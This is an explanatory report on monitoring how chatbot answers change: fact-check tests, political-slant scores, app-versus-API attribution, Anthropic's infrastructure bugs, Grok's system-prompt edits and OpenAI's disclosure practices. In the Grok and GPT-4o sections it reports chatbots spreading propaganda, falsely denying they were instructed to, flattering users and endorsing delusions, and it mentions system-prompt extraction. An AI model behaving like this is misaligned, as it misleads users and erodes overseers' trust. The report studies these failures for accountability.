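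Results for single chatbots are also based on few prompts. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims 10 percent of the time and Gemini 16.67 percent. These percentages fit 30 prompts per chatbot, with three errors for Claude and five for Gemini, a difference that chance could easily produce. Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated nearly half of those it was given a year later. With 30 prompts in each round, its errors would have risen from 0 to 14, too large an increase to be chance if the questions had been the same. But the questions changed, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from Perplexity and how much from harder claims.

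NewsGuard first named the chatbots in its results in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Before then, it published only combined figures, so outsiders could not follow a single chatbot from round to round. Headline figures from different editions also may not count the same failures. The July 2025 edition of *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) covered how often chatbots repeat false claims "or decline to provide an answer", while the 2026 editions mention only repeating them.

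In May 2026, NewsGuard tested the same 11 products on ten claims. Its public page gives no overall rate, and readers have to fill in a form to download the report. In both 2026 rounds, NewsGuard listed a version only for ChatGPT (5.2), so readers cannot tell whether the other companies replaced their models between rounds.

In August 2026, NewsGuard's researchers worked with the US broadcaster NPR on a separate test, using 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but that some search engines' AI summaries should be treated with more caution. This doesn't show that chatbots had improved since January, because the questions were new. NewsGuard could measure change more directly by repeating some old claims in every round. But those claims would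 become easier for chatbots to handle as corrections accumulated online, so NewsGuard would also need to record which sources each answer cited.

### The same questions before and after a fact check

Since February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact have asked several Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about a claim just before publishing a fact check, then repeated the question afterwards, when the available information had changed. Full Fact (2026) identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

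Publishing a fact check often helped chatbots correct false answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT and Grok had accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three corrected themselves after the fact check appeared. But two Gemini models kept calling an AI-generated image of Earth genuine. Grok dropped a false claim about something New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had said, but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

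Some corrected answers cited Full Fact's own articles, which is good evidence that the new articles, rather than silent model updates, caused the corrections. Full Fact does not report repeated answers from before publication, so the trial can't show how many corrections would have happened anyway. Asking each question several times on the same day would help to estimate that number.

OpenAI objected that the API used in the test did not represent the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT, and Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models. Google's complaint matters for learning how Gemini answers now, but an old dated version is useful for measuring change because the provider has no reason to keep improving it. Full Fact specified three Gemini versions but requested ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without choosing a particular model, so the Gemini results are better suited to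 comparisons over time.

### Daily questions and repeated reviews by journalists

Another Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is closer to a fixed panel. The charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. One of their five criteria was whether a model gave materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

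Many answers were accurate, and none of the models repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Recurring errors included old figures presented as current and rules from one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Asking each model the same questions daily for ten weeks produces about 70 answers per question. That is enough to show when a lasting error began, as long as the wording and scoring stay fixed. An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right again on Monday is weaker evidence of a change, because an unchanged model could give both answers.

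The BBC has tested chatbots more than once, with journalists judging the answers. In the first study, published early in 2025, it gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity its own news content and asked them questions about the news. Metaxa and Engler report that 19 percent of the answers introduced factual errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for a larger study of the same four products, involving 22 broadcasters from 18 countries working in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that AI routinely misrepresents news content in every language and country tested.

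Most of these broadcasters took part only in the larger study, so its overall results can't show whether the chatbots had improved since the first one. The EBU's full report separately compares the BBC's two rounds, which is a fairer way to look for change. Two rounds still can't show when a change happened or whether it was gradual. Journalists may also become stricter with experience, which the BBC could check by having them rate some first-round answers again.

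### Political slant in successive versions

Most evidence on political slant compares models with different names. In May 2026, Phan and colleagues published scores for several leading models on their paired questions about subjects such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. Higher scores mean that a model treated the two subjects more evenly (sentiment consistency) or gave more real help (helpfulness consistency).

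| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The two Grok models have the highest and lowest sentiment scores in the table, 22 points apart. The name "Fast" suggests a model built for speed, so the two may differ in type as well as in age, and the gap does not show a steady decline at xAI. The score also doesn't show which side a model favors, since a model that always treats the left more kindly can get the same score as one that always treats the right more kindly. GPT-5.5 was the judge for all the scores, including its own, but the team found that other leading judges ranked the models in the same order.

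A developer who switches between these two Grok models knows about the change, but someone using an app called simply "Grok" might not.

SpeechMap is a project that records which sensitive political requests models will carry out. In April 2025, it found that GPT-4.1 was slightly more willing to engage with such requests than its predecessor but clearly less willing than earlier OpenAI models, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Microsoft's Azure service added its own filter, which blocked nearly 60 percent of SpeechMap's prompts, so the choice of host could matter more than the model version.

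AI Watchman compares two named versions of OpenAI's moderation endpoint on 3,774 texts. The older version, labelled July 2024 in the data, flagged 12 of them. The newer one flagged 89 or 90 in every complete wave from June to September 2025. The texts were identical and the newer version's results hardly varied, so the difference must come from the switch between versions.

Developers' documents often make such comparisons harder. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, examined twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of open chat models. They write that model cards, which describe a model, list scores on trustworthiness tests without the dates of the tests. Developers routinely reuse the same scores for later checkpoints, which may behave differently.

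There is much less evidence that political answers change while a model's name stays the same. The unexplained sudden changes in the 2024 election study may be an example, but the hourly API tests did not include political questions. The largest well-documented shift remains the sudden drop in GPT-4's response rate to opinion-poll questions in 2023, which happened between two dated versions that developers could tell apart by name.

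## Finding out what caused a changed answer

Once tests show that a service's answers have changed, an observer can look for the cause by keeping parts of the service fixed and checking whether the change remains. The steps below start with the one that takes the least effort.

| Step | Result | Causes this result removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Repeat the question at least 20 times over several hours | The new pattern persists | Chance, stored replies |
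| 2. Ask the control questions | Their answers have not changed | An outage or a general change to the model |
| 3. Switch web search off | The change is still there | Search results and edited web pages |
| 4. Ask through the API as well as the app | The API shows the same change | The app's system prompt, filters, memory and routing |
| 5. Request a dated version as well as the alias | Both have changed | A switch of the alias to a new version |
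| 6. Send the questions to an open-weight copy on the observer's own computer | Its answers have not changed | The observer's own software and judge model |
| 7. Check the news and the dated answer key | No relevant fact has changed | Events in the world |
| 8. Ask the provider | It confirms or denies an alteration | Whatever its records can exclude |

If the change instead disappears when search is off, the search tool or the pages it found are the likely cause. xAI described such a case in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname in July 2025, it had none, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

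Steps 3 to 6 need captures from before the change. Someone who first switches search off in October can't know what the model answered without search in September. A monitor should therefore send a few borderline questions by every route in each wave.

Nobody outside the company can run a copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so step 6 uses an open-weight model instead and tests only the observer's own tools. If the service hosts an open-weight model, the observer can run the same weights and compare the answers directly. A change that appears at the host but not in the copy must come from something the host did, such as editing a prompt, installing new software or loading different weights.

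When asking the provider about a change, it helps to give the hours in which it appeared and attach captures. Anthropic has twice said that detailed user reports helped it find faults.

### Comparing the app with the API

Suppose that refusals in a chat app rise from 10 to 40 percent between two waves. Over the same period, refusals from the dated version of the model, queried through the API, go from 10 to 12 percent. The part of the rise that comes from the layers above the model is

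(40 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 28 percentage points

These layers include the system prompt, filters, routing, search and memory. Each of the four percentages is based on 140 answers, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 12 points and the true figure is probably between 16 and 40. With 20 answers each, the margin would be 32 points and chance could explain the whole result.

The subtraction assumes that without changes to the upper layers, refusals in the app would have risen by the same two points as in the API. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It fails if the app no longer runs the dated version. If the provider had moved the app to a newer model that refuses 38 percent of the time through the API, the new model would account for 28 of the 30 points and the upper layers for only two, the reverse of the first calculation. An observer should therefore also query any newer versions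 that the API offers.

The assumption can also fail when two layers affect each other. If the app's system prompt already includes an instruction to be careful about elections, the model may be close to refusing many questions on the topic. Retraining that raises the refusal rate by two percentage points in the API could then raise it by 15 in the app. Where the provider publishes the app's prompt, an observer can add it to the API requests and see whether the gap between the API and the app shrinks.

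API requests can also carry hidden instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prefix prompts that xAI has published and that the company inserts into API requests to Grok. If a provider tightened the API's prompt and the app's prompt on the same day, refusals would rise in both, and subtracting the API's increase from the app's would hide part of the effect.

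Users met a real case of an app changing while the API stayed the same in spring 2026, when they complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product and states that the API was not affected:

- **4 March to 7 April.** The company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium.
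- **26 March to 10 April.** A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour.
- **16 to 20 April.** A new line in the system prompt limited most final replies to 100 words.

Engineers found the effect of the new line by ablation, which means removing lines from the prompt and repeating the tests to see what each line does. One test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. The company had tested the line for several weeks before release without seeing any harm.

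An outsider comparing Claude Code with the API would have correctly traced the problem to the product, but could not have told the three changes apart from that comparison. Daily captures would have helped, because if answers recover on the day a company undoes a change, that is further evidence that the change was the cause. Most monitors would still have missed the bug, since they open a new conversation for each question and never return to one after an hour.

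### Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025

Answers can also get worse without anyone deciding to change the model. In August and early September 2025, Claude's users reported poor or inconsistent replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's explanation. The first bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The second was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, which corrupted text from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and text from Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates other software for the chips, and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

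The eight steps would have ruled out many causes here, but not enough to identify the actual one. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's running incident report, lists the app, the API and Claude Code as affected. Comparing the app with the API would therefore have ruled out the app's system prompt as the cause. That would have left the inference software and the weights, and an outsider could easily have concluded that Anthropic had secretly swapped in a cheaper model. The company denied this and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

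The share of answers that changed can help distinguish a server fault from a replaced model. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, so the usual servers would have answered about 84 of 100 requests sent in that hour. A replacement model would normally change all 100 answers. But a provider that moves only some users to a new model also changes only some answers, so this evidence is not decisive. An observer could also request the same dated version through another cloud company, since a fault on one company's servers should not appear on another's.

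Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's servers, and the company has an interest in denying that it cut quality to save money. But its account is specific enough to check against stored answers. If it is accurate, corrupted text from Opus 4.1 should appear in answers collected from 25 to 28 August and then stop.

Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs. According to passages Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company's tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The company reported two bugs on 9 September and described three in its full analysis later that month. A provider can therefore be mistaken when it tells someone who reports a problem, in good faith, that nothing is wrong.

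### Grok's system prompt

The causes of several changes in Grok's political answers in 2025 are unusually well established, because xAI confirmed them. In February, users on X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it.

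On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, users had asked about the name of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. These questions served as accidental controls. Because the subject came up in reply to all of them, the cause was probably something the service added to every request, such as a system prompt. CNBC reproduced the behaviour and asked Grok whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, and Grok answered no. xAI then announced that someone had bypassed the company's review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its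 revision history.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company used ablation to find the responsible lines. They included instructions not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

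### What the published prompts made possible

Once the prompts were public, outsiders could compare versions line by line. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, had linked a rightward turn in Grok's answers to a new version of the prompt. An update two months earlier had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new version included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if Grok could support them.

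A diff shows that the instructions changed but not how the change affected the answers. To test this, The New York Times sent 41 political questions to Grok's API with system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This method is close to an ideal attribution test because the reporters varied the prompt and kept the questions the same. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

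By 11 July, the updates had shifted answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompt clearly affected the answers, but less uniformly than its wording suggests. The test could not fully recreate what users saw on X, where Grok reads the surrounding posts.

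Later edits could be inspected in the same way. After the problem with the surname, xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and then appended the words "even when asked". Willison found both edits in the public revision history. xAI also added an instruction to base responses on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, because Grok had searched for Musk's views when users asked for its own.

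The public history was incomplete, though. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July replies, did not appear in any earlier published version. xAI updated the repository by hand, so the published text could differ from the instructions in use. In August 2026, its GitHub page still listed the last prompt update as 18 November 2025. An observer can't conclude from this that the prompt has stayed the same since then. Having the software that installs each new prompt also publish it would solve this problem.

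### Two records of OpenAI's models that seem to conflict

Two monitoring projects appear to disagree about whether OpenAI's models changed in the summer of 2025. Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 19 OpenAI endpoints and flagged no changes during a combined 6.9 years of observation. AI Watchman recorded GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rising from 20 to 60 percent between 18 August and 1 September. Chauvin's team was also collecting GPT-4.1's log probabilities in August.

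The simplest explanation is sampling noise. With one answer per page, a ten-page topic could show a rise this large by chance about one time in twelve, or a rise or fall this large about one time in six. AI Watchman follows 421 topics, so some changes like this are likely to be noise. If this one was, both records are right, and there was no model change for logprob tracking to detect.

A filter for one topic would also fit both records, because it wouldn't change the reply to the prompt "x", but the details make this explanation somewhat less likely. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences, whereas GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code for blocked content. A separate filter would more likely have produced a code or a fixed message. Also, neither OpenAI's moderation endpoint nor GPT-5 showed a rise. The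 paper suggests that the company may have been testing a policy on one model. This is possible, but no other evidence supports it.

The field study could have missed a real change to the weights because its alarm threshold was high. It raised an alarm only when the probabilities of the reported tokens changed by a typical factor of at least about 2.7 and the shift was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning in laboratory tests, but those tests didn't use this strict rule. Light retraining on one subject could easily have stayed below the threshold.

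Finally, the two projects sent their requests by different routes. AI Watchman used OpenAI's Batch API, a cheaper service for work that can wait, while the other team sent single requests every hour. If OpenAI ran batches on different machines or software, one route could have changed without the other. The host can matter, since the same study flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure but none at OpenAI.

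The following captures would have separated these explanations:

| Explanation | Israel pages, 20 repeats each per wave, by batch | The same pages by the ordinary API | Log probabilities after "x" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling noise | No lasting rise | No lasting rise | Stable |
| Filter or instruction for one topic | Refusals rise | Refusals rise | Stable |
| Small change to the weights | Refusals rise | Refusals rise | Small shift |
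| Change to the batch service only | Refusals rise | No rise | Stable |

Sending each of ten pages 20 times would have taken 200 requests per wave and cost about $3 at AI Watchman's prices. Saving the log probabilities of the first token in each reply about Israel, which GPT-4.1's API provided, would have been even more informative, because a rise in the probability of "I'm" or "Sorry" would have shown up within a few requests. Testing short extracts from the same pages would have shown whether the model's replies depended on the subject or the length.

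AI Watchman reran several pages 100 times to check its abortion result but did not do the same for Israel, and those reruns can no longer be done. Chauvin's team could still search its hourly records from late August for a shift too small to trigger the alarm. Until someone does, noise is the best explanation, and a small change to the weights is much less likely.

### Why timing does not establish a motive

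The rises that AI Watchman recorded on Israel and abortion coincided with news about ceasefire negotiations and a Texas bill against abortion medication. According to the project's paper, there is too little evidence to tie either change to political pressure.

A false alarm can easily coincide with a news story. Suppose 21 of the 421 topics show a false alarm in a wave, the average for a 5 percent threshold, and a tenth of all topics are prominent in the news that fortnight. About two of the false alarms would then match a news story. Researchers tend to notice those two and pay less attention to the other 19. They can avoid this by writing down before an event which answers should change and in which direction, then checking all of them afterwards.

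Waves two weeks apart also can't show which day a model changed. GPT-5's new refusals are dated 2 September, the day before Texas legislators passed the bill, but the model could have changed well before that week's debate. Even a change that can be dated exactly may have an innocent explanation. The refusals on America.gov began on the day it launched, when reporters were posting answers that contradicted Trump, but engineers are also likely to adjust a new service on its first day.

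The case for a political motive is stronger with Grok because Musk stated his intent publicly. In June 2025, he objected when Grok replied that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. xAI later changed the prompt, and the New York Times' test showed that the answer on political violence changed with it. By contrast, in its statement about Grok's May replies on South Africa, xAI identified the edit that caused them but did not explain why someone made it.

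## What providers disclose and what the law makes them keep

An observer who has traced a changed answer to the provider can then check whether the provider announced the change. AI companies publish version names, release notes and retirement dates, mostly so developers can keep their software working. These documents can help date a change, but they rarely mention political answers.

### What a model's name guarantees

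In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic makes an unusually clear promise that it never updates the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name and releases any new version under a new name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can still change. If a fixed version of Claude began refusing the election panel's question about fraud in 2020, the promise would rule out retraining but not a new filter. Anthropic tells developers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences.

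A model's name doesn't always show whether its version is fixed. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a fixed version even though it has no date, but the similar claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to the newest version within a week of release, according to the company's *The next generation of Claude Models*.

Developers who use OpenAI's models have had trouble finding out when an alias switched to a new version. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one of them asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to the version of 6 August 2024. A reply listed the version behind each alias, but without dates. The 2024 election study had dated that switch to 2 October using only the model's answers.

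The model most ChatGPT users get is also hard to pin to a fixed version. In June 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model in ChatGPT, and Neowin reports that the API offered it as "chat-latest". OpenAI changed the model's style on 28 May in both ChatGPT and the API without changing the name. *Feature Request* had already called for a dated version of the earlier GPT-5 chat model, so that its behaviour would not change after researchers published results about it.

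Google and xAI also offer fixed names and "latest" aliases. In late 2025, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before moving an alias to a new model. DeepSeek repeatedly moved the name deepseek-chat to new models during 2025 and announced the changes in a changelog. It also published the weights, so an outsider with enough hardware could still run the old model.

Some APIs return a backend identifier, a short code for the configuration that produced the reply. OpenAI introduced one called system_fingerprint in 2023, and xAI and DeepSeek adopted the same field. If the code changes on the day refusals begin, the observer has reason to suspect the provider's software. The code doesn't show what changed, and a new filter or an edit to the app's system prompt may leave the code unchanged.

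According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, and earlier versions reject unusual temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models. Observers therefore can't use B3IT on these models, because it works only at temperature zero. B3IT, which looks for near-ties between two tokens, is one of the cheapest tests.

### Published prompts and hidden substitutions

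Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat apps in August 2024 (Willison, 2024), but the published record is now partial. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search turned on use other versions, which the company doesn't publish. A question about this week's election news will usually need search, so an edit to the instructions behind that answer might never appear in the public text. xAI publishes Grok's prompts, but the July 2025 episode exposed gaps in what it publishes.

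OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears directly on the panel's question about why officials let noncitizens vote. But the models may not behave as intended, and their answers may change before or after the Model Spec is edited.

The name ChatGPT also covers several models at once. When GPT-6 arrived in the chat tab in October 2026, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, while users of the free and cheapest plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Earlier, in July, ChatGPT switched people who used up their GPT-5.5 Instant allowance to a smaller model that did not appear in the menu. Anyone who monitors ChatGPT by sending hundreds of questions through one account could trigger such a switch and mistake it for an update. They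 should record the account's plan and any notice about limits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that many users soon complained that the model had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that this behavior went against OpenAI's own Model Spec.

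OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. In this stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

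OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with an edited system prompt, and the old model again. A monitor that ran only on 23 and 30 April would have missed these changes, because the old model was in use on both dates.

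The emergency instruction also made the cause harder to find from outside. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and identified differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI said the fault came from training and that it had edited the prompt to contain it, so someone who compared only the prompts could easily have mistaken the fix for the cause.

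OpenAI partly disclosed the update in a 25 April entry in its *Model Release Notes*, which mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and described the model as more proactive. Nothing in the entry indicated that ChatGPT would begin endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI later admitted that its notes had lacked detail and that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

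The release notes need archiving too. The entry on the rollback is dated 29 April but refers to an explanation that OpenAI did not publish until 2 May. Someone must have edited the entry after its date, and the edit is not marked.

In that explanation, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Later in the post, it promised only to "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. Willison (2025) welcomed the fuller account and expected OpenAI to finally publish proper release notes.

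### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI has announced many small updates since then, but some of them late and others in only one of its two sets of notes.

| Change | When OpenAI made it | First note or explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length in o4-mini | About the start of June 2025 | 6 June, when OpenAI reversed it |
| Routing of sensitive chats to other models | September 2025 | A blog post on acute distress, then a fuller explanation after complaints |
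| Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10 January 2026 | 4 February |
| More measured tone in GPT-5.2 Instant | 10 February 2026 | 10 February |
| Better handling of advice and constraints in GPT-5.5 Instant | 24 June 2026 | 24 June, in the ChatGPT notes only |
| More reliable facts and more focused answers in GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 August 2026 | 6 August, in the ChatGPT notes only |

The o4-mini case came only a month after the promise. The model notes have an entry for the new version's withdrawal, after automated monitoring detected more content flags, but none for its release.

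The routing change matters more for political questions because it depends on how a person writes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, said the system could switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic. The Decoder reported that the switch was obvious only to users who asked the model about it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users also could not turn the switching off. Someone who wrote "I'm frightened that the election was stolen" might therefore reach a different model from someone who asked neutrally about election fraud.

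OpenAI's cut in thinking time in January 2026 was a silent change. The company had lowered two settings on purpose and a third by mistake, and told users 25 days later, on the day it corrected the mistake. It couldn't have announced the accidental change before it knew about it, but it could have announced the two intended ones on 10 January.

OpenAI has mostly stopped listing the limitations of its updates, as it had promised to do. The entry for a June 2025 voice update did list them, including odd changes in tone and occasional gibberish. None of the entries for 2026 updates to the Instant models does. They mention clearer writing or a warmer tone, but give no rates of refusal or error. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary "dead ends" and caveats. That change could have affected how often the model refused or hedged on election questions,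 but users could not tell from the note.

Even so, the notes are better than some earlier ones. In its November 2024 entry for a GPT-4o mini update, OpenAI said only that it had updated the model and who would receive it. The company has partly kept its promise about announcing updates but has not kept the one about limitations.

### When a provider retires a model

Stored captures preserve a model's old answers, but a model can answer new questions only while it still runs. Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer query it unless its weights are public or another company still hosts it. Otherwise, a reporter in 2027 couldn't use the archive to learn how a retired model from 2025 would have handled a claim that nobody tested at the time.

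Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Once a model is retired, requests to it return an error. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted a year, from 5 August 2025 to 5 August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Anthropic commits to keeping its newest models until at least November 2027, a year before the presidential election that the 20-question panel covers. These dates apply to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own dates on some of their services, so an old model may remain available there a little longer.

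Under its API retirement policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seem to count as generally available, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027, three months later. It may have adopted the six-month minimum after that announcement. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, though this is more realistic for a large company than for a small research team.

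In the app, notice has been shorter. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, older models disappeared from each consumer account as soon as it got the new one (Willison, 2025). After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI now generally keeps a model for 90 days after its successor appears. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints from people who preferred that model to its replacement, GPT-6.2.

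Retiring a model can also change a conversation already under way. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT in June 2026, existing chats continued with GPT-5.5, so later replies came from a different model than the earlier ones still on the screen.

Several findings about changed answers are becoming impossible to check:

- **The unexplained steps of September 2024.** Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026. Researchers can no longer send the election study's old prompts to these models on Anthropic's own platform to find out whether an edit to the study's software caused the step.
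- **AI Watchman's refusals.** OpenAI will shut down the original API version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Until then, researchers can still estimate GPT-4.1's usual refusal rate on the Israel pages for a few dollars.
- **The State Department's switch.** StateChat moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1. Anthropic retired the first on 30 November 2026, so outsiders can no longer ask both models the same question through their makers' APIs.

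### Preserved weights and the limits of access

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights long term, and in November 2025 it specified that it will keep those of publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also hopes to make past models publicly available "at some point".

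The commitment preserves the option of testing a model later, which deleting its weights would permanently remove. If a court or a research agreement required it, Anthropic could load the old weights and run a new question. But the commitment gives outsiders no right to run such tests, and Anthropic has set no date for general access. Researchers would depend on the company whose behaviour they wanted to examine, which raises the question of whether providers should be the ones keeping the weights.

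Weights alone can't reproduce an old app. A provider would also need to keep the system prompts, filters, memory feature, search results and inference software, and record when each was in use.

### What the law requires

The law requires companies to document their models in some detail, but it generally doesn't require them to keep the models' answers or tell users when those answers change.

In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Providers must write technical documentation about the model's design, training and testing, keep it up to date, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give a smaller set of information to developers who build on the model. Open-weight models without systemic risk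 are exempt from these duties. The public gets a summary of the training data, but no history of the model's behaviour.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Signatories agree to update a model's documentation when the relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep the old documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Retraining a model would normally require new documentation, but a one-line edit to an app's system prompt might not, even if it changed every answer about an election.

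Providers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code includes harmful manipulation among those risks, so it could cover a large covert campaign through a chatbot, but probably not an ordinary rise in refusals. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to log events and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Systems intended to influence how people vote can count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that answers election questions isn't normally intended for that.

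US federal rules come closest to regulating political answers themselves. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and are neutral and nonpartisan. A vendor can disclose ideological judgments built into its model by sharing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should put these principles into their contracts. The agency sees the vendor's documents but does not have to publish them.

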